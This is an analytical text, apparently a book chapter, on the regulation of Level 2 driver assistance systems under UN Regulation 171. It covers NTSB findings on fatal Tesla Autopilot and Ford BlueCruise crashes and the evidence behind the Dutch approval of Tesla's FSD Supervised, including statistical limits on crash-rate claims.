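Regulation 171 took effect on September 22, 2024. It covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS), which steer and control speed continuously under the driver's supervision. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), equates them with Level 2. Carmakers can still get approval for simpler lane centering under Regulation 79.

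The wording shows how much the approach changed. The text uses "shall" for requirements a system must always meet, "shall aim to" for those it will usually meet but may sometimes fail to, and "shall be designed to" for those where an authority can judge the design more easily than the performance. For instance, a system "shall aim to" avoid a collision that it has detected.

Regulation 79, for example, requires a car to complete a lane change in less than five seconds. Regulation 171 instead requires the car to finish "without undue delay", so timing the maneuver can't show whether it complies.

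Some numerical limits remain, including the 50-newton override force and the jerk limit. The limit of 3 m/s² also remains, but a car may exceed it in a bend if it shows the driver what is happening, stays controllable, keeps to the speed limit and has no active attention warning. The system must also be able to slow down for a bend. Regulation 79 has no such requirement for category B1, which covers only steering. A car that slowed down early enough would not run wide in a bend, as the Ioniq 5 in *OpenLKA* did.

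The carmaker sets the system boundaries, the conditions within which the system can assist the driver. These may include speed, weather, road type and the state of the lane markings. When the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must notify the driver at once and end its assistance in a controllable way. If it detects an approaching boundary, it must warn the driver early enough for them to prepare.

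A system that mistakes a wet tar seam for a lane line cannot detect that it has reached one of its declared boundaries. For each declared boundary the system cannot detect, the carmaker has to convince the authority that this does not make the system unsafe. The carmaker will probably argue that the steering stays gentle and the driver will correct it, which depends on the driver watching.

### When the driver looks away

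Regulation 79 requires the car to check only whether the driver is holding the wheel. Under Regulation 171, the car must monitor the driver's eyes as well, with head position as a backup. The table gives the latest time for each step above 10 km/h, counted from the moment the driver lets go or looks away:

| | Regulation 79 (B1), hands off | Regulation 171, hands off | Regulation 171, eyes off the road |
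|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 15 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road | 5 s |
| Stronger warning | 30 s | 15 or 20 s | 8 s |
| Instruction to take control | – | – | 13 s |
| Final response | Steering switches off by 60 s | Car begins a safe stop by 25 or 30 s | Car begins a safe stop by 18 s |

The last row shows the biggest improvement. A system that switches off can leave nobody steering, which is the danger Becker and colleagues pointed out. A DCAS has to bring the car to a stop instead. If this happens more than once, the driver must not be able to switch the system on again until the car is next started.

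The eye monitoring can count a look back at the road as renewed attention after only 0.2 seconds, so a driver could read a message in a series of four-second glances. Carmakers must have a strategy against this, but the regulation sets no limit on the number of glances. According to the regulation, monitoring also cannot directly detect a driver whose eyes are on the road but whose mind is elsewhere.

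### Audits, road tests and crash reports

An authority uses three kinds of evidence to decide on an approval and check it later. It audits the carmaker's documents and its safety management system, the procedures by which the company finds and handles hazards. The audit covers dangers caused by faults, the subject of ISO 26262, and dangers that arise without a fault, the subject of ISO 21448. The authority or a technical service also tests the car on a track and on public roads. Simulations can add to this evidence if the carmaker shows they are credible.

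The third kind comes from cars already sold. A carmaker must notify the authority as soon as practical after learning of a crash that set off an airbag or injured someone badly enough to need medical help, if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before. The five-second window ensures that a crash still counts if the system switched off just before impact. The carmaker must then investigate whether the system contributed to the crash.

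Once a year, it must also report the number of such crashes, the distance driven with the system active, how often the car began a safe stop for an unresponsive driver, and how often the system switched itself off and why. An authority can use the distance to calculate a crash rate.

The required figures leave out most near misses. If a driver grabs the wheel to avoid a barrier, the event isn't counted, because the car has not crashed and the system has not switched itself off. Wang and Zhou found in their study of takeovers that such cases are common. An authority can agree with a carmaker on additional data, and driver takeovers would be an obvious choice.

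### Evidence about a process, and why networks need it

Before Regulation 171, the 03 series of Regulation 79 already required audits of the methods that carmakers use to ensure safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2017). Under Regulation 79, an engineer can check lane centering against a short list of numbers. Regulation 171 depends more on audits because a DCAS may also handle roundabouts, turns and parked vans, which vary more than any list of track tests could cover.

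Numerical limits on steering cannot show that a network will interpret an unfamiliar road correctly. When an authority examines a hand-written controller, it can at least use the formula to work out how the controller will behave between test speeds. With an end-to-end policy, four good runs are weak evidence that a fifth will go well under different shadows. It therefore makes sense to ask how the carmaker chose the training examples, which failures it looked for, and how it will find the ones it missed.

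Tests are also harder to repeat with a network, because no two drives produce exactly the same images, and a small difference can change the network's decision in ways engineers cannot easily predict. A 2026 proposal to amend Regulation 171, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), includes clarifications on the repeatability of algorithms that are not rule-based.

Retraining raises a further problem, because an update can change the steering everywhere at once. A carmaker must give the approved software an identifying number and notify the authority of changes to the approved type. The authority then decides whether to require more tests. This check is useful only if the authority has staff who can judge what a retrained network might do differently.

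The main weakness of process evidence is that the carmaker produces most of it. The regulation sets no maximum rate of misread lane lines and no minimum number of test kilometers, so two competent authorities could reach different decisions about the same system. Because other countries recognize the approval, the Dutch approval of Tesla's system matters far beyond the Netherlands, and carmakers have some reason to choose the authority they expect to be easiest to convince.

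A better remedy than fixed numerical limits is to publish more of the evidence, including the yearly crash rates, so that outsiders can compare one authority's decisions with another's. Fixed limits would not solve the problem, because a limit on misread lines would mean little without an agreed set of roads on which to count them, and a carmaker could train its network to do well on that set.

### Hands off the wheel, and maneuvers the car starts itself

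The original text of Regulation 171 allows lane changes and other maneuvers that the driver commands or confirms. It has empty paragraphs, marked "reserved", for hands-off driving and for maneuvers that the system starts on its own. A UN task force has extended the regulation with a 01 series of amendments and then a 02 series.

GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, endorsed the 02 series in January 2026. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based road safety campaign group, the series allows a car to start a maneuver such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The driver's hands may be off the wheel on motorways but must be on it on all other roads. The driver must keep watching the road in both cases.

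The committee that votes on UN vehicle regulations adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Separate rules for fully automated cars, adopted at the same round of meetings, take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The 02 series will probably enter into force then too.

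Norway's representative welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but argued that more hands-off driving and system-initiated maneuvers could bring DCAS too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The difference matters because an automated system must handle everything within its operating domain, while a DCAS can rely on the driver to notice what it misses.

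ETSC objects that better assistance makes drivers less attentive. The car does more of the driving, but the driver remains fully responsible and may have to intervene in a split second after a long period of watching. ETSC also argues that a camera can check where the driver is looking but not whether the driver is thinking about the road. Regulation 171 acknowledges both points in its introduction and warns that drivers tend to supervise less as a system improves.

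At the January meeting, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. The task force's chair replied that each series adds new uses and does not correct safety defects in the previous one. GRVA's chair added that the regulation was expected to improve safety and that safety data from any delegation would be welcome.

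The reply explains why the regulation changes so often but doesn't answer the question. Experience with hands-on driving would be the natural evidence for deciding whether to allow hands-off driving, but GRVA endorsed the 02 series while its chair was still inviting countries to supply data.

A better argument for the change is that holding the wheel is only a rough sign of attention, since a driver can do it while reading a phone. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more directly. A driver who is watching the road with free hands may notice a hazard sooner than one who is looking down with a hand on the wheel.

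A driver whose hands are free still needs time to reach for the wheel. Under the acceleration and jerk limits, the worst permitted steering error moves a car 62 centimeters off its path in 0.7 seconds. If reaching for the wheel takes another 0.3 seconds, the offset grows to 1.31 meters. In the 3.6-meter lane used earlier, the 1.8-meter-wide car would be about 40 centimeters over the line before the driver began to steer. Carmakers have to design for the driver's reaction time, so an authority could reasonably require lower steering limits when the driver's hands are free.

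The proposal on repeatability would originally also have allowed hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads under the 01 series. In May 2026, Norway asked what the safety benefit would be, and France's expert said the concept was meant only for the 02 series. GRVA amended the text and sent it to a vote in November.

### Self-certification in the United States and China's planned standard

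The United States has no type approval. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, none of which sets performance requirements for lane centering. A company can release a new steering network without showing it to NHTSA first. The agency investigates crashes afterward, as it did with openpilot, and orders recalls.

ETSC nevertheless thinks the US has an advantage, because carmakers there must report crashes involving these systems to one national agency. It describes Europe as "driving blind" by comparison and wants an EU road safety agency that can investigate independently. That description is somewhat too harsh, since Regulation 171 also requires crash reports, but these go to the authority that granted the approval, which may be in a different country from the crash. A supplement to the 01 series gives guidance on sharing such reports through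 a common database. It passed by 41 votes to 0, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025).

Type approval can stop a poor system before anyone buys it, but only if the authority recognizes the problem in documents and a limited number of tests. Improvements reach drivers sooner under self-certification, but a series of crashes may be the first strong evidence of a defect.

China plans a mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance, its term for Level 2. In January 2026, its representative told GRVA that China was still developing the standard and was following Regulation 171 closely. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) describes separate mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4. The Level 2 standard will affect far more drivers for now, because most new passenger cars in China already have a Level 2 system.

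## The Mountain View and Ford BlueCruise crashes

openpilot's safety code, the lower ASIL ratings and UN Regulation 171 all rely on a driver who notices the system's mistakes in time. Three fatal crashes in the United States test that premise. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla steered out of its lane and the driver did not steer it back. In San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024, two Fords stayed in their lanes and drove into stopped vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not order them, examined all three.

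### Six seconds in Mountain View

On the morning of March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X was heading south on US Highway 101 toward a left-hand exit. It was in the second lane from the left, which continued along the highway, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. The leftmost lane led to another road. A paved wedge called a gore opens between the two lanes where they separate, with a concrete barrier at its far end.

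Tesla's partial automation, Autopilot, was controlling both speed and steering. The NTSB calls its steering function, Autosteer, a lane-keeping assist system, but it steers continuously and is therefore lane centering. Wagman (2020), in *Tesla crash*, sets out what the NTSB learned from the car's log:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | The car follows another vehicle 25 meters ahead, with cruise control set to 75 mph |
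| 5.9 s | Autosteer begins to steer left, 171 meters from the barrier, and detects no torque from the driver |
| About 5 s | Autosteer loses the lane lines it had tracked on both sides and starts to follow lines to the left |
| 3.9 s | Cruise control no longer detects a vehicle ahead, and the car speeds up from 61.9 mph |
| About 3.5 s | The car is near the middle of the gore, and Autosteer tracks the lines on both sides of it |
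| 0 s | The car hits the end of the barrier at 70.8 mph |

The driver did not brake or steer. The collision warning gave no alert, and automatic emergency braking did not activate. The driver died of his injuries, which were worse because an earlier crash had wrecked the crash attenuator, the device that cushions the end of the barrier, and the state had not repaired it.

The steering error also made the Tesla speed up, because once it left its lane it was no longer following another vehicle and cruise control accelerated toward the set speed. The car hit the barrier with about 31% more kinetic energy than it would have had at 61.9 mph.

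The steering was probably not violent. If the car moved three meters sideways and straightened out in the 2.4 seconds before it was centered in the gore, it needed about 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. That is below the 3 m/s² limit in openpilot and Regulation 79, so such a limit would not have prevented the crash.

### A gore that resembled a lane

For the last 3.5 seconds, Autosteer did what a lane-centering system should do between two clear lines, but it treated the gore as a lane. The log recorded high confidence in the right-hand line, which was a real line marking the edge of the gore. A confidence value for a line does not indicate whether the space beside it is a lane.

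Wagman reports that NTSB staff could not pinpoint why the car left its lane, but thought the cause was probably a combination of faded lines, bright sunshine and the vehicle ahead. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View* (2018) mentions a video by another Tesla driver that suggests the solid line between the lane and the gore was in poor condition. If the camera missed that line, the next clear one to the left was the far edge of the gore, and the car may have followed the middle of what looked like a widening lane, as in the earlier exit example. The vehicle ahead was less than a second away and would have hidden part of the road where the gore began.

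This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for why Autosteer began to steer left almost a second before it lost the lane lines. Unless the rounded times are misleading, losing the lines cannot have started the turn. Perhaps the estimated left-hand line had already begun to bend along the gore while the software still counted it as tracked, but the published timeline does not confirm or rule this out.

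The error happened more than once. GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* describes a trip on February 27, 2018, when Autosteer turned the steering wheel of the same car six degrees toward the same gore. Two seconds later, with the driver's hands on the wheel, the steering turned back. In the car from the earlier worked example, six degrees at the steering wheel would produce a sideways acceleration of about 0.6 m/s² at 100 km/h and move the car 1.2 meters sideways in two seconds, which gives an attentive driver time to correct it. According to ABC7 News, the driver had to take control at this spot on more than one earlier trip.

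The driver had thus caught the same error before. On March 23, the sensors did not detect his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash, and The Almanac reports that his hands were off it for about a third of the half-hour trip. A game was open in the foreground on his phone. The records cannot establish that he was looking at it as the car turned, so the NTSB says only that the game likely distracted him. He evidently knew about the fault at this exit, but a driver who knows about a fault may not watch for it on every trip.

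The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and the driver failing to respond because of distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring, which relied on steering torque, contributed to the crash. In an earlier fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds.

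### Two Fords that stayed in their lanes

Both 2024 crashes involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. In its hands-free mode, drivers can use it only on highways that Ford has mapped and selected, at up to 80 mph. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the crashes from the cars' data:

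| | San Antonio, February 24, 2024 | Philadelphia, March 3, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Struck first | A stopped Honda CR-V | A stopped Hyundai Elantra, behind a stopped Toyota Prius |
| Deaths | The Honda's driver | The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius |
| Last alert to watch the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
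| Eyes on the road in the last 5 s, according to the car | 1 s | 5 s |
| The car's verdict on the driver | Attentive | Attentive |
| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |

The lane markings were visible and the steering worked, so a study that measured only the cars' lateral offset would have found nothing wrong.

In San Antonio, the road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions on the center screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for a total of 4 seconds and at the road for 1 second, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. He told the police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

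Ford's software gave no alert during those five seconds because it warned drivers only after they had looked away for five seconds without a break. Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. Regulation 171 permits the same two thresholds.

When the Ford alerted its driver eight seconds before impact, the Honda was about 270 meters away. The Ford needed about 120 meters to stop, given a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s². The driver must have looked up at the road in response, since the alert ended, but he did not notice the Honda and was looking at the screen again three seconds later.

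Euro NCAP, the European program that rates the safety of new cars, sets stricter rules for its top scores. A car has to warn the driver after a three-second look away, or when shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within 30, and the count resets only after the driver watches the road for two seconds. If the San Antonio driver was looking at the screen before his last alert, that alert would have come two seconds earlier under the three-second rule. The rule on accumulated glances might have triggered another warning, unless he had watched the road for two seconds in between, but the data from before the final five seconds are too sparse to tell.

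### A phone at the top of the steering wheel

In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking through the windshield for all of the last five seconds before the crash. The one image it saved shows her holding a dark rectangular object, most of it outside the frame. The NTSB seated a driver of similar height in the same position in another Mach-E, with a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking through the windshield. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it could not detect a phone in the driver's line of sight.

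Ford would need different remedies for the two crashes. In San Antonio the camera measured the driver's glances correctly but the software misinterpreted them, so a better rule could help. In Philadelphia the direction of the driver's gaze alone could not show what she was looking at, so the system would also have to recognize the phone, or the way people hold one.

The NTSB had no access to the contents of her phone and could not interview her, so it treats phone use only as likely. The evidence that she was drunk is stronger. The NTSB estimates from a hospital test that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. The camera was not designed to detect impairment.

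The driver may also have had little time. The road's shape let drivers see at least 160 meters ahead, or about five seconds at her speed, but a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her swerved around the stopped cars and may have blocked her view of them until late. Under the braking assumptions above, a car needs about 114 meters to stop from 72 mph and 55 meters from 45 mph. Her speed therefore removed most of the margin an attentive driver would have had.

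### Why the cars did not brake

Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stopped car that its sensors have never registered as moving, though a driver might expect it to. Both Fords were traveling faster than 65 mph. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph threshold.

Ford's reason is that at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped vehicle, and sudden braking at highway speed endangers the traffic behind. Ford told the NTSB that it weighs this risk the same way the rest of the industry does. The concern is legitimate, but the design relies on automatic emergency braking and the driver to respond to a stopped vehicle.

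Emergency braking requires even more certainty. It activates only when the combined camera and radar data reach the highest confidence level on a scale of 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the stopped Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 meters away, with a confidence of zero. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored this information saved nothing about the crash. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to respond to a stationary vehicle under such conditions, including high speed and darkness.

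Hands-free steering worked at up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph at night the driver was in practice the only safeguard against a stopped vehicle. This is a bigger flaw than any single missed detection. Ford could have limited hands-free driving to 65 mph, but cars would then be slower than much of the traffic on a 70 mph highway, and cruise control would still have to detect the obstacle.

Ford also sells a version of cruise control that reads speed limits. BlueCruise does not require this feature, and drivers can set the feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB infers that it was off in the Philadelphia crash because the car was going 27 mph over the limit. Even if it had been on, its most permissive setting would have allowed 65 mph in the work zone.

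From September 2029, a new US standard for emergency braking will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and to at least apply the brakes at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph that starts braking 146 feet from an obstacle would hit it at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, that reduction in speed lowers the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash from about 76% to less than 1%.

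### How reliable steering weakens supervision

When a driver steering by hand looks at a screen for long, the car drifts. At half a meter per second, it moves 80 centimeters sideways during a 1.6-second glance, and the driver has to look up and correct it. Lane centering removes that feedback, so the San Antonio driver could look away repeatedly without the car's position in the lane showing that anything was wrong.

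In Mountain View, the Tesla left its lane, which anyone watching could have seen. In the two Ford crashes, the cars steered well enough that the lack of supervision wasn't apparent. Better lane detection might have prevented the Mountain View crash. It could not have prevented the Ford crashes, and it might make such crashes more likely if drivers come to believe that the car needs less watching.

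Some of the research behind this concern did not involve automation. NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard that appeared once they looked up. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds, and none of them crashed. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe showed people brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed it 57% of the time, even though the hazards were obvious, and a good lane-centering system fails far less often than 1% of the time.

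Several studies found that drivers using partial automation handled phones and other devices more often, or looked away from the road for longer, than they did when driving manually. Part of the difference may arise because people tend to switch these systems on when the road is easy and they would be more relaxed anyway. Reagan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing two systems from the same carmaker. Drivers with the newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, did other things at the wheel considerably more than drivers with the older one.

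Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura tried the opposite approach, making it easier for the driver to share the steering. This made the lane centering less exact, but drivers stayed more engaged. The system is worse by the measures used earlier to judge controllers, such as deviation from the lane center. It may still be safer with a driver involved, though the benefit applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel.

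In a study by Victor and colleagues, some drivers had their eyes on the hazard and their hands on the wheel but did not act, because they expected the car to respond. None of the eye and hand monitors described so far would flag such a driver. Expectations also vary by make. In a survey of owners of three makers' systems, the share who were comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%.

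A driver's inattention can cancel out improvements in the system. As a made-up example, suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one error in 1,000, so an uncaught error occurs once in a million miles. If engineers reduce errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver grows used to this and misses one in 100, the rate of uncaught errors stays the same. The driver also misses more errors in parts of the system that have not improved, such as braking for stopped cars.

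The evidence does not prove that BlueCruise caused the two drivers' inattention, since people also look at navigation screens and drive drunk in cars without it. The NTSB attributes both drivers' distraction to overreliance on the system, and the evidence for this is stronger in the San Antonio crash. That driver had owned the car since it was new and kept looking back at the screen despite two alerts within half a minute. In Philadelphia, the NTSB could not establish how familiar the driver was with BlueCruise, and alcohol alone could explain her failure to react.

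The three crashes also cannot show how often supervision fails, because the NTSB investigates cases in which nobody caught the error. The successful correction in February 2018 is known only because the same car crashed a month later. Wang and Zhou's study of takeovers suggests that drivers intervene early in many cases. The crashes do show that failures of supervision are foreseeable, since the drivers became distracted in ordinary ways that the monitors either missed or failed to stop.

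### What Tesla, Ford and the regulators have done

After the Mountain View crash, Tesla changed its software, according to Wagman. One update was meant to detect faded lane markings better. Another made the car warn more promptly when it sensed no hands on the wheel and had no valid lane line or vehicle to follow. In the crash, those conditions held from about 3.9 seconds before impact. Distracted drivers in the research cited earlier began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, so such an alert might have come in time. Tesla also added a function that brakes for some unidentified objects in the car's path, though mainly to warn the driver and make a crash less severe.

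After the NTSB released its findings on another Autopilot crash, in Culver City, California, Tesla said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2019) that its data showed drivers using Autopilot were safer than those without assistance. It added that the car repeatedly reminded drivers to pay attention and locked them out if they ignored the warnings. The safety comparison, even if sound, would not show that the reminders worked. The Mountain View driver had his hands off the wheel for minutes during a half-hour trip without being locked out.

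After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and asked NHTSA to make them mandatory. NHTSA (2020) replied in June of that year, continued its research, and joined SAE committees on the subject, but had issued no standard by March 2026. NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest in the work. The NTSB then replaced these recommendations and asked NHTSA directly to require monitors that count repeated short glances and can distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone.

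The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require partially automated cars to record more data and notify their makers of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The national crash reports that ETSC admires are therefore less complete than they look. By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports on Level 2 crashes and Ford had filed 35. The NTSB attributes much of the gap to the data that Teslas transmit automatically.

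In two recommendations, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring in the same ways and to change BlueCruise in new vehicles so that emergency braking is always on and the speed control limits excessive speeding. In letters dated April 14, 2026, it asked Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation to reply within 90 days.

The recommendation on speed addresses a cause of the Philadelphia crash. Keeping emergency braking on would not have changed the outcome of either crash, because neither driver had switched it off. The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines on maximum speeds that reflect what each system can do. It did not ask Ford to make cruise control respond to stopped vehicles above 65 mph, or to end hands-free driving at those speeds.

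## Tesla FSD Supervised: approval in Europe, investigation in the United States

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, works on far more roads than Ford's BlueCruise. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at intersections in towns as well as on highways, while the driver watches the road. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve it. At the time, NHTSA had two open investigations into the American version.

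### What Tesla has disclosed about its network

According to Tesla's release notes, FSD version 12 replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ code for city-street driving with one end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips. Version 12 reached customers in early 2024, and later versions extended the network to highways.

Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, explained the reasoning in October 2025 with the example of a large puddle. A car can drive through it or go around it in the oncoming lane, and the better choice depends on the puddle's size and how much of the oncoming lane is visible. Trade-offs like this are hard to write as rules, but recordings of human driving contain many examples.

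It is unclear from the release notes how much hand-written code remains, or whether separate code checks the network's steering commands before they reach the wheels, as the panda does for openpilot. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla for other details that are not public, including how FSD classifies lane markings, what role maps play, and what the car does when map and camera data conflict. Tesla may ask the agency to keep its answers confidential.

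Test results and crash details are also hard to obtain. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its crash reports, and the Dutch approval file is sealed. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026), Tesla wanted an assurance that its data would stay secret.

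RDW replies that it is limited in what it can publish because carmakers share commercially sensitive information during an approval. That is a good reason to withhold the network's design, but a weaker one for withholding results, such as how often the car misread a lane line in the rain, because a competitor could learn little from them about how to build the system.

### An approval outside the existing rules

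UN Regulation 171 covers systems like FSD, but its original text allows neither hands-off driving nor maneuvers the car starts by itself. RDW therefore combined the regulation with Article 39 of the EU's approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858. Article 39 lets an authority approve new technology that does not fit the existing rules if it is at least as safe as those rules require. RDW granted the provisional approval on April 10, 2026, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. The approval applied only in the Netherlands at first, though other EU countries may recognize it.

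Ford also used Article 39 for hands-free driving with BlueCruise, as RDW pointed out when it announced the Tesla approval. But Ford's exemption is for motorways. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), by the campaign group ETSC, argues that FSD appears to go beyond even the 02 series of Regulation 171, which requires hands on the wheel except on motorways.

FSD uses sensors to check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel immediately. The car warns an inattentive driver and, if the inattention continues, temporarily locks them out of the system.

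RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an assessment that lasted more than 18 months. RDW tested the system for over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather, and completed more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometers that cars with FSD had driven in Europe.

These figures measure the amount of testing, and RDW has not published the results. Even if the car passed all 1,000 runs, and the runs were a random sample of driving situations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about one in 330 runs.

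RDW compared data from Teslas using FSD with data from the newest Teslas without it. This is a better comparison than one with the average car because both groups have similar brakes, bodies and emergency systems. RDW also checked how Tesla collected the data, and RDW's own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

RDW does not specify who drove the FSD cars or which events it compared. It calls the cars "test vehicles", and a trained tester is likely to drive more carefully than an ordinary owner. Serious crashes are too rare for 1.8 million kilometers of driving to show much about their rate. Suppose ordinary Teslas have one every two million kilometers. The test cars would then have a 41% chance of driving the whole distance without one if they were just as risky, and a 64% chance if FSD halved the risk, so a record with no serious crashes would barely distinguish the two cases.

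RDW's conclusion became more cautious. In April it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". In a later explanation, published after a parliamentary debate on June 16, it called FSD "at least as safe". Both times, RDW attributed this to strict driver monitoring, not to the quality of the network's driving.

For now, RDW also requires Tesla to file safety reports monthly instead of yearly. This is a useful precaution because Tesla can update the network in every car at once. Under yearly reporting, Tesla would not have to report a problem introduced by an update in May until the following year, unless it led to a crash serious enough for immediate notification.

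### 24 million kilometers without a "relevant incident"

According to RDW, almost 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands with FSD on board after the approval, "without any relevant incidents". How low an incident rate does this show?

If incidents happen at random at a constant rate r, the chance of driving a distance d without one is

e^(−r·d)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when r·d is about 3, so

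r = 3 / 24 million km = 1 per 8 million km

The record is therefore good evidence against a rate higher than one incident per eight million kilometers. For minor collisions, that would be reassuring. For deaths it is far too weak, because the safer European countries have roughly one road death per 200 million kilometers driven. The next table shows how likely a clean record would be at several fatality rates:

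| Deaths with FSD, compared with ordinary driving | Expected deaths in 24 million km | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 0.06 | 94% |
| The same | 0.12 | 89% |
| 5 times as many | 0.6 | 55% |
| 25 times as many | 3 | 5% |

A system five times as deadly as ordinary driving would still have had a better than even chance of this record. Showing with the same confidence that FSD is no deadlier than ordinary driving would require about 600 million kilometers without a death. If the first 24 million took ten weeks, the Dutch fleet would need almost five years at that pace. It would take less time with a dozen countries taking part.

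The calculation also depends on what RDW counts as a relevant incident, which it does not define. The term could cover every crash with an injury, or only crashes in which RDW believes the system was at fault. The 24 million kilometers may also include driving with the system switched off, because RDW describes them as the distance driven by cars equipped with FSD. If the system was on for half the distance, the bound doubles to one incident per four million kilometers.

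The record reflects the drivers' corrections as well as the software's driving. Suppose FSD made a dangerous mistake every 2,000 kilometers and drivers failed to correct one in 10,000 of these. Over 24 million kilometers, drivers would have corrected about 12,000 dangerous mistakes, and there would still be a 30% chance of no incidents. The combined performance of drivers and software is the right thing to measure for a Level 2 system, as long as the drivers stay as attentive as they were in the first weeks.

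In April, ETSC asked RDW how it had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. The Dutch record was too short to show whether drivers become overreliant in that time, because the 24 million kilometers come to just 600 per car, perhaps ten hours of driving. The San Antonio driver, by contrast, had owned his Ford since it was new.

### Professional drivers and honking horns

Tesla made its own safety case in an "evidence dashboard" it sent to regulators across Europe. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the dashboard for a Reuters investigation, which Claims Journal republished as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Tesla compared FSD cars driven by its own professional engineering drivers with Teslas driven by ordinary owners across Europe, so a difference between the two groups could come from the drivers, the software or both.

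The FSD cars had also covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates. Tesla instead counted what it treated as signs of danger, including honking, infrequent use of turn signals, hard braking, sharp cornering and automatic emergency braking. The researchers consider honking and turn signals poor indicators of crash risk. FSD signals automatically when it changes lanes, so it would score well on that measure even if it changed lanes at the wrong moment. Hard braking is a better indicator, but the researchers note that its link to crashes is not well established either.

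All seven concluded that the study provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. Their criticism applies less directly to the Dutch approval. RDW's 1.8 million kilometers (about 1.1 million miles) exceed the sample the researchers described, so RDW must have had other data. Those data may have the same flaw, depending on who drove the test cars.

A better comparison would follow the same drivers on similar roads with and without the system. Because countries allowed FSD at different times, researchers could do this by comparing how crash rates changed among Tesla owners in countries that had just allowed it and in countries that had not. They would need Tesla's data by country and month, including how far each car drove with FSD on.

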